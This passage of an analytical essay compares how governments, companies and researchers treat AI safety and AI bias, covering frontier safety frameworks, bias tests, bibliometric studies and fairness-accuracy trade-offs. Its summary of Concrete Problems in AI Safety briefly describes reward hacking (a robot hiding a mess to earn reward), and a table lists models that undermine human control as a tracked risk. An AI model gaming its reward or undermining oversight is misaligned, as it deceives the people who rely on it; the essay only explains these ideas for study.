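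Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also from July 2025, applied a similar idea to American models. It says that language models bought by federal agencies should be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build in. It also criticizes a model for changing the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

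The order uses "bias" to mean political slant. It does not forbid suppliers to compare error rates between groups, but it does not require them to, so a model could comply and still rank equally qualified applicants differently by race. A developer that had worked on both problems might worry that correcting unequal treatment of groups would look like adding political slant. If it adjusted a model to stop preferring men for engineering jobs, it would have to persuade an agency that it had removed a distortion rather than added one.

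The order relies mainly on transparency for enforcement. It lets suppliers comply by disclosing information such as a model's standing instructions and evaluations, and it discourages agencies from demanding the model's internal parameters. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to ask for documents describing the model and a way for users to report problems. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Biden's and Trump's officials disagreed about what bias is, but both relied on developers to describe their own models.

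### Which risks can hold back a model

Companies show their priorities most clearly in their frontier safety frameworks. The table compares the 2025 versions of three frameworks with tests the same companies published that year.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
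| Risks that can hold back a model | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control |
| Tests for group bias | Stereotype test in the GPT-5 system card | Stereotype test in the Claude system cards | Hate speech, as part of general content-safety tests |
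| Tests for political slant | About 500 questions, graded for five kinds of slant | 1,350 pairs of opposed requests | Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in Anthropic's test |

Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic, for example, loosened its commitment to pause development when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. But OpenAI's published criteria show that at least one company left out discrimination deliberately. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

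Bias fits the first two criteria well and the rest badly. The hypothetical recruitment model that wrongly rejected 80,000 people would fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severity, and discrimination in hiring existed before computers. OpenAI would presumably also say that a developer can correct bias. The EU's legislators took the opposite view, deciding that harm to fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Both sides know that a rejected applicant can apply for another job but may never get the lost one back, so they disagree more about values than facts.

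The lists also depend on judgement about borderline risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Five months later Google DeepMind, looking at similar technology and much the same research, added harmful manipulation to its list.

### How companies test for bias and slant

System cards do cover bias, but as a result to report. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a benchmark called BBQ, which asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions include enough information to answer and others don't. For example, a passage might mention a grandfather and a grandson and ask which of them was bad with phones. If the passage gives no clue, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype.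 The test is easy to run and repeat, but a model can pass it and still rank CVs unfairly, because ranking CVs is a different task from answering multiple-choice questions.

In 2025, OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to emotionally charged, and used a model to grade the answers. OpenAI looked for answers that dismissed the user's view, amplified it, presented opinions as the model's own, covered only one side, or refused without good reason. It estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

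Anthropic tested whether models put equal effort into paired requests, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). One of Anthropic's own models did the main grading, but Anthropic checked the results with other graders and published the method, which makes favouritism easier to detect. Each company still chose its own definition of neutrality. Equal effort is a sensible standard for disputed policies such as a tax, but it works poorly when one side contradicts a settled fact.

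Observers connect this work with the order on "woke AI". Both companies sell to the government, and both published within four months of the order. But they also had other reasons to do the work, since users of all political views complain about slanted answers. Anthropic had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. The order may have affected when the companies published more than whether they did the work.

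### What companies do not publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how the company built a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company earns a point if it has made the information public.

The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after release. An outsider studying bias would most want to know about the training data, which is a common cause of bias, and about what happened after release, when the effects of bias appear.

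Part of the fall came from changes to the index. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators to be more demanding and added companies that disclose little. But some companies that had taken part before also dropped sharply. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, which is more than stricter marking would easily explain.

A company that published a full account of a badly biased model would still earn its points on the index. The index weights every indicator equally, so a developer can make up for withholding information about its data by disclosing things that are easier to share. The index does not test whether the disclosures are true.

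### Daily practice

Official documents omit most of the evidence needed to judge whether separate workstreams function well. A remit does not indicate how many people work on a subject, and a system card seldom records who asked for a delay and was overruled. The 2023 plan for Britain's institute and the press release that replaced it do not show whether a large team lost its work or no such team ever existed.

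*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. They also found it hard to show results, because their employers rewarded measurable work and ethics was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on to make changes. Many relied on personal persuasion, and risked their careers when they raised a problem.

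The 25 interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, and people who have had a frustrating time may be more willing to talk to researchers. The experiences are still relevant to the proposal to merge the teams. An ethics specialist who joins a product team still has to work to its launch date, while one in a separate office may not hear about the product until it is nearly finished. Either way, the specialist's influence depends on whether anyone has the authority to hold back a release because of bias, and none of the three frameworks in the table gives anyone that authority.

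## What publication records show about the research communities

Safety teams and ethics teams draw on two research fields that developed separately. If governments and companies treat safety and bias as different problems because their experts do, publication records should show the same division in who writes papers together and what those papers discuss.

### Two fields from the mid-2010s

*Studying People to Study AI* traces both fields back to older work on technology ethics and safety engineering. The two fields became organised in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI in practice.

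Research on fairness, accountability and transparency began as a workshop for machine-learning researchers. Investigations by civil-society groups added to the interest, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). The first full conference took place at New York University's law school in February 2018, more than four years after the workshop began, and included lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. The conference, now called ACM FAccT, is one of the field's two main venues. The other, AIES, also began in 2018.

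FAccT papers have dealt with fairness more often than with the other two subjects in the conference's name, transparency and accountability. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified the 2018–2021 proceedings and found that 69% of papers dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability. A paper could count under more than one subject. They also asked people connected with the conference which values it should add, and the answers included safety. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed took part, so the survey doesn't show how common that view was.

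AI safety got its technical agenda from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
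- **Reward hacking.** It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because it earns its reward when no mess is visible.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to learn what to throw away although people can check its choices only occasionally.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean offices and behaves dangerously in a factory.

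None of these problems requires superintelligence, and Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. They listed fairness and transparency among "related problems", along with privacy, security, abuse and policy, and expected useful overlap with their own work. Some overlap already existed in an experiment they proposed, which was to build a speech recogniser that can detect when it is likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech. Existing systems made more mistakes on such recordings and were overconfident about them. The paper classed this as distributional shift, but a fairness researcher could reasonably call it bias.

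Later safety agendas kept the same division. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) also supported work on fairness, privacy and ethics while classing it as related research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original problems with real cases to find what the technical framework had left out.

The safety field also had community networks that the fairness field did not share. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community built on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and on concern about human extinction. Its members connected through web forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research. But in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed safety research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work on a wide range of risks throughout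 the life of an AI system, much of it unrelated to extinction.

### Why both fields study transparency

In fairness research, transparency has mostly meant explanations for affected people, such as applicants refused a loan. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* links explainability to recourse and contestability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers raise concerns about explanations that are missing, unsuitable or impossible to act on. Safety papers focus more on understanding, monitoring and controlling the model itself.

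Safety researchers did not always regard the study of model internals as their subject. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" as a related problem. One of them, Chris Olah, later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and this work became a large part of safety research. But people were looking inside neural networks decades before anyone did it for safety, as Barez, Wu and colleagues show in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In 1991, for example, Jeffrey Elman plotted how a small network's internal state changed as it read a sentence word by word.

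*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts how language researchers had been studying model internals since about 2016 and had a popular workshop on the subject from 2018. When safety researchers turned to language models in 2021, they used much the same methods but formed a separate community. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed publication in case it helped others build dangerous AI. Many of the established researchers didn't know the new community existed. When they found out, they complained that it was rediscovering their results.

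These two groups studied the same subject with similar methods, but they still separated because they had different friends, funders and places to publish. A gap between two groups of authors is therefore weak evidence that their work requires different skills, which weakens the argument that safety and bias need separate teams for that reason.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. Many of the remaining papers were irrelevant, so they used a language model to filter those out, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

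They then scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety terms scored 1, a paper with only ethics terms scored 0, and anything in between was "mixed". They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

| | Only safety terms | Only ethics terms | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
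| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations take place within one community. They drew a network of authors with at least two papers, linked everyone who had written together, and calculated the share of links that joined two people in the same category, which sociologists call homophily. They take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work *exclusively* on safety or exclusively on ethics.

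That is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, where 51% of the same authors are mixed, apparently because the calculation used only two categories. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links are with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the two groups, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Links within a group would then be 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, and that total includes no links to a third category.

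Roytburg and Miller also cannot have dropped the mixed authors, because homophily would then have been 100%. An author with only safety terms can never have written with an author who has only ethics terms, since their joint paper would have put the same terms on both records. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one side, presumably the one whose terms that author used more. The 83.1% therefore means that most collaborations are between people who lean the same way, and about half of those people have published with both vocabularies.

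The method also increases measured homophily. Coauthors both get their paper's terms on their records, which makes them more likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but shuffling also breaks this link between coauthorship and shared labels. The check shows that the clustering is real, but not how much of it comes from researchers preferring their own field.

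The keyword lists may, however, exaggerate how many authors are mixed. "Testing" and "validation" are safety terms, so a study that tests hiring software for racial bias could count as partly about safety. The lists also split transparency terms, counting "interpretability", "explainability" and "AI transparency" as safety but plain "transparency" as ethics. A paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants, a classic ethics subject, could be counted as purely about safety if "explainability" were the only listed term it used.

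### How fragile are the links?

Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and they repeat this in the version published in July 2026. Their detailed results are about authors, not papers. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of safety and ethics authors, and 88.1% of these chains passed through one of the best-connected 5% of authors.

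The figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled at random, so it is little evidence that the connection between these groups is especially fragile. Nearly all the concentration arises because a few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together. Removing them would make it harder to trace a path between any two researchers, whatever their labels.

Safety and ethics authors are also only modestly farther apart than chance would predict. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. An ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author, so the ethics community looks more like a loose collection of small groups than a closed camp.

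Roytburg and Miller covered only conference papers, leaving out the preprints, company reports and forum posts where much safety research appears. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who skip conferences because three months is too long to wait, or because everyone they want to reach already works with them. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a good deal of safety research.) The most isolated safety researchers are probably missing from the network, in which case the real gap is wider than the one Roytburg and Miller measured.

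### What the papers discuss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the papers' contents instead of their authors. The latest version of their study covers 3,555 papers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and scored each one from 1 to 4 both on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the concerns of the two fields. Treating scores below 3 as low and the rest as high gives four modes of engagement. The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

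| Mode | Engages with the other field's positions | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's category names are stronger than their scoring justifies. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper on robot navigation gets the same label because it has no reason to mention them. They describe coexistence as groups sharing a venue while talking past each other. But their scoring also counts a paper as coexistence if it treats one problem as both a safety and an ethics problem without discussing the other field's views, which some people would call integration.

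Open hostility is rare. About 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers confront the other field, for instance by arguing that talk of future threats obscures present harms. Indifference is much more common, since 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field.

The scoring was not very reliable at first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with its scores, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced the human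 scores.

Better scoring would probably change the 95.4% figure little, but it might change the small categories substantially. The human check included only 100 of the papers that the model had first called disengaged. If just 2% of all the papers given that label were misclassified, about 67 would belong in other categories, which is more than the total in critical bridging.

The two sets of papers also came from different kinds of sources. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. The 1,780 safety papers, which include preprints, come from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Part of the difference in vocabulary may therefore arise because the conferences are open to lawyers, while the laboratories mostly employ engineers. This selection also leaves out bias research published at general AI conferences.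 At least 1,610 of Roytburg and Miller's 2,959 pure ethics papers appeared outside FAccT and AIES, and these may well include the technical work closest to safety.

### Problems in common

Even so, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found many problems that both fields study. Besides interpretability, these include unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, misuse, and how to teach a system human values. Both fields also study distributional shift, one of the original five safety problems. Safety researchers study whether a model's performance drops when conditions change, while ethics researchers study whether it becomes less fair. The hospital whose model was trained on too few scans from group B would need to check both, and could use the same test data to do so.

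Among papers that engage with the other field, none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational ones deal with robustness and resistance to attack, compared with about 20% of disengaged papers. The engaged papers are much more likely to discuss whose values an AI system should follow. So the two communities argue about values while working separately on technical problems they share. One of the two researchers assigned papers to these topics and nobody checked the assignments independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

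This gives some support to the argument from expertise, since most researchers evidently can publish without using the other field's work, but it doesn't show that they should. For example, a paper on a safety filter can look complete even if the researcher never measured whom the filter wrongly blocks.

### Did divided research divide policy?

Roytburg and Miller argue that each research community gives policymakers an incomplete picture, and that governments then treat the risks as competing priorities. One of their examples is the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they say largely neglected bias, but the edition that left bias out was the one from 2026.

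There are several reasons to doubt that the division among researchers caused the rules to be separate. Discrimination law and product-safety law were already separate before either research field existed, so separate rules evidently don't require a divided research community. Such a division is evidently not enough to produce separate rules either, since legislators in Brussels and Sacramento had the same divided literature to draw on, yet the EU put safety and discrimination into one risk-management process while California wrote a law about catastrophes. Britain gave its AI institute responsibility for bias in 2023 and took it away in 2025, with no sign that the research communities had moved apart in between.

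It could still have shaped particular institutions, most plausibly those concerned with frontier models. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* reports that members of the safety community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, and that policymakers have turned to them for solutions. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became head of safety at CAISI, the American government's testing centre, as Transformer notes. A government that hires from one community is likely to adopt that community's view of the problem. But Christiano's career shows only that such a route exists, and the commerce secretary set CAISI's priorities.

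Fairness researchers seem to have offered legislators less than safety researchers have. Laufer and colleagues found that FAccT's work on accountability up to 2021 was mostly about self-governance, such as auditing tools and industry standards, and said little about regulation or enforcement. If some places have weaker rules on bias than on catastrophic risk, this lack of research on regulation may be part of the reason.

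Policy and money can also influence research. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI. A researcher who depends on such grants has a reason to choose subjects the funder cares about. Government institutes that award grants can have the same effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, but they acknowledge that it may be a main driver of the hostility between the fields.

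Neither study can distinguish between these explanations. Roytburg and Miller combine six years of papers into one network, so it cannot show whether researchers drifted apart before or after governments separated the subjects. A network for each year would help with the timing. Establishing influence would also require finding out whom officials consulted while drafting a rule and what they changed as a result.

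## What mathematics shows about conflicts between the three

Mathematics can show whether safety, transparency and fairness conflict in a simplified system with fully specified behaviour. The answers are certain if the assumptions hold, so people can disagree mainly about whether real systems meet those assumptions.

### When a conflict is a real trade-off

Suppose a developer could build any of several systems, each scored for safety, transparency and fairness. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The *frontier* is the set of systems that no other system dominates. A trade-off is a move from one system on the frontier to another, where a gain on one property always means a loss on another. If a system is not on the frontier, its developer can improve at least one property without making any other worse.

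A change that raises fairness and lowers safety therefore doesn't prove that the two conflict. In the earlier scoring example, a third version of System A might have beaten both the original and the retrained one. Better data or a larger budget can also move the frontier.

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) apply this idea to accuracy and fairness. They count a change as more accurate if it lowers both groups' error rates, and as fairer if it narrows the gap between them. In one of their examples, a yes-or-no score is wrong for 25% of one group and 33% of the other. If the algorithm isn't given each person's group, the only way to narrow the gap is to rely on the score less, which raises both groups' error rates. Closing the gap completely means ignoring the score, which gives both groups an error rate of 50%. An algorithm that is given the group can close the gap with less loss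 of accuracy by leaving the worse-off group at 33% and raising the other group's error rate to match.

Neither option improves predictions for anyone, but some people might still choose one. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of participants chose more equal payments even though everyone received less. A new input that was especially informative about the worse-off group could make such a choice unnecessary.

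### A safety filter and two groups

Suppose a filter scores every message and blocks those above a threshold. The scores of harmless messages from group A follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmless messages from group B score 0.5 on average, perhaps because the group writes in a dialect that was rare in the training data. Harmful messages from either group score 3 on average. The standard deviation is the same in every case, and the two groups send equal numbers of each kind of message.

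| Filter | Harmless A messages blocked | Harmless B messages blocked | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Threshold 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Threshold 2 for A, 2.5 for B | 2.3% | 2.3% | 23.4% |
| Threshold 1.8 for A, 2.15 for B | 3.6% | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| Better classifier, threshold 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Better classifier, threshold 1.7 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9.7% |

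Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 looks like a trade-off between safety and fairness. The filter misses far less harm, but the gap between the groups' false-positive rates grows from 4.4 to 9.2 percentage points.

The developer could close the gap by giving group B a higher threshold. With thresholds of 2 for group A and 2.5 for group B, the filter wrongly blocks 2.3% of harmless messages from each group. But it then misses 30.9% of harmful messages from group B, which raises the overall share of harmful messages missed from 15.9% to 23.4%.

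Compared with a single threshold of 2, thresholds of 1.8 for group A and 2.15 for group B miss slightly less harm, block slightly fewer harmless messages on average (4.3% against 4.5%), and shrink the gap to 1.4 points. The single threshold was therefore not on the frontier, at least by those three measures. Separate thresholds do better because a score of 2 is stronger evidence of harm in group A than in group B. In group A, that score is 4.5 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones, but in group B it is only 1.9 times as common. Blocking B's messages at that score catches little harm for each harmless message blocked.

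Group A could still object, because its false-positive rate rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. If each group's rate counts as a separate property, each filter does better than the other on at least one property. Separate thresholds also require information about each sender's group, which the developer may not have or may not be allowed to use. An attacker could also imitate group B's style to get the higher threshold.

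At a threshold of 2, a classifier without the 0.5 shift has no gap between the groups and misses no more harm than before. The developer could then lower the threshold to 1.7, which would keep average false positives at about 4.5% but cut missed harm to 9.7%. The developer would still have to trade off missing harm against blocking harmless messages, but this would affect both groups equally.

Whether a developer can remove the shift depends on its cause. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap between two groups' error rates into three parts:

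gap = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |

Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is error from a type of model that fits one group badly. A more flexible model can reduce it. Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training data, so more examples from the affected group can help. Noise is error that remains even in the best possible prediction from the available inputs. If noise differs between groups, a model using the same inputs can be expected to close the gap only by making predictions worse for somebody, so the only good remedy may be to measure something new about people.

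Chen and colleagues tested this approach on predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and book ratings, and found that collecting data often reduced disparities without losing accuracy. Their results don't show how often the same is true of safety filters. The 0.5 shift is invented, and only experiments can show how large the gaps in real filters are.

### Fairness standards that conflict with each other

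The best-known impossibility results are about fairness alone. They grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true.

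Her argument needs only four quantities. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the precision, the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. In a group of *N* people:

- The number correctly rated high risk is *pN*(1 − FNR).
- The number wrongly rated high risk is (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR.
- By the definition of precision, the ratio of wrong to correct high-risk ratings is (1 − PPV)/PPV.

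Dividing the number of wrong ratings by the number of correct ones, setting the result equal to that ratio and rearranging gives:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people from each group, with a precision of 60% and a false-negative rate of 30% for both.

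| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly rated high risk | 357 | 273 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 238 | 182 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 48.6% | 29.8% |

If the tool instead had false-positive and false-negative rates of 30% for both groups, a high-risk rating would be correct for 71% of the Black defendants who received it and 60% of the white defendants. A judge would then have a reason to treat the same rating differently depending on race.

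Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% turn out to reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
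- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software. It also has an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal.

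How much this matters depends on the size of the differences. With base rates of 20% and 22%, and the same precision and false-negative rate as before, the false-positive rates would be 11.7% and 13.2%, and many people would accept a gap that small. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that a large set of models can meet the standards if they are relaxed slightly. But adding standards doesn't solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of standards to any finite list. It also shows that, when base rates differ, removing all information about group from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves nothing that helps predict the outcome.

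These results also assume that the tool does not change how people behave. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an institution equalises the groups' error rates by partly randomising decisions, then adjusts penalties or rewards until both groups comply with the rules equally often. This makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict, but people who receive the same decision may face different fines or sentences because of their group. The method could work for tax compliance but not for disease, because people can't choose whether to have a disease.

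The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues don't involve safety or transparency, so they give no reason to expect a conflict between safety and fairness. They also don't explain the hospital model's gap in missed diagnoses, because they concern groups with different base rates, and both of the hospital's groups had a base rate of 2%.

Equalising error rates between groups can conflict with safety. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) supposed that a court wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible while detaining 30% of defendants. They proved that the best rule is a single threshold on each person's true risk. The filter's single threshold did worse because its scores overstated the risk from group B. Using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they estimated that the best rule would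 detain 32% of the Black defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones. Equalising those rates would require separate thresholds for Black and white defendants, and violent crime committed by released defendants would rise by about 7%.

That is a trade-off between safety and one standard of fairness, if the number of people detained and the information about them stay fixed. The 7% is an estimate from one county, based on a risk model that was only moderately accurate. The data also record arrests, an imperfect measure of crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that courts have other options, such as giving released defendants more support. If support reduced reoffending, it might improve safety without changing the fairness of detention.

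### Protecting a model against attack

An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by training the model on images altered to cause as much error as possible. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that this protection is unequal across classes. On unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, adversarial training raised the error rate from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars and from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats. Under attack, the ordinary model got every picture wrong, while the adversarially trained model got 34.3% of cars and 82.7% of cats wrong.

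They explain the result with a model of two classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Suppose there is a single measurement, on which the easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can move any example by 1 towards the other class. Ordinary training minimises the average error without an attack, which puts the boundary between the classes at −0.34. Adversarial training minimises the average error under attack, which moves the boundary to 0.24.

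| Error rate | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class, no attack | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Hard class, no attack | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Easy class, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Hard class, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average, under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The attack in effect pushes the two classes closer together, so they overlap more. The best way to reduce the total error is then to make fewer errors on the compact class and accept more on the spread-out one. In this example, adversarial training lowers the average error under attack, which would improve an overall robustness score, but it raises the error on the harder, spread-out class even when an attack happens.

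The proof assumes a linear boundary and two equally common classes with normal distributions and unequal spreads. The gap disappears when the spreads are equal. The classes are kinds of object, not groups of people, so the result is not direct evidence of social bias. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system could protect some ethnic groups better than others in the same way, but they didn't test this.

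Their remedy shows that some of the disparity was avoidable. During training, it gives more weight to classes with high error rates and uses stronger attacks on them. On CIFAR-10, one version cut the error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5% for the worst class and from 56.4% to 52.7% on average, but raised the average error on unaltered pictures from 15.5% to 17.0%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the same version improved all three measures, so ordinary adversarial training was not on the frontier there.

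Other researchers have continued this work. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes methods that adjust the strength of the attack for each class or train directly for the class with the worst results. *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to measure the disparity in an existing model without retraining or attacking it, so developers now have little reason to report only average robustness.

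### Publishing a rule that people can exploit

Transparency can conflict with accuracy when people change their behaviour to suit a published rule. Researchers call the study of this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes it as a game in which a decision-maker publishes a rule and people then respond to it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compare publishing the rule with hiding it. A simple version of their model has a lender and many loan applicants:

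1. Applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those who score at least 0 would repay a loan, and the others would not.
2. The lender chooses a threshold and approves everyone whose final score reaches it.
3. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by holding several credit cards. Each point costs one unit of effort, and getting the loan is worth two units.
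4. Anyone below what they believe the threshold to be raises their score exactly that far, unless it would take more than two points.

| Actual threshold | What applicants believe | Lender's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, so nobody adapts | None |
| 0 | 0, because the lender published it | Approves 47.7% of applicants wrongly |
| 2 | 2, because the lender published it | None |
| 2 | 1.9 | Refuses 47.7% of applicants wrongly |
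| 2 | 2.1 | Refuses 4.0% of applicants wrongly |

Secrecy would work perfectly if nobody could learn anything about the rule, but rules leak, and applicants can learn from other people's results. A lender that expects applicants to adapt can publish a threshold of 2, which everyone who would repay can just reach and nobody else can. This avoids mistakes but makes good applicants put in up to two units of effort to qualify.

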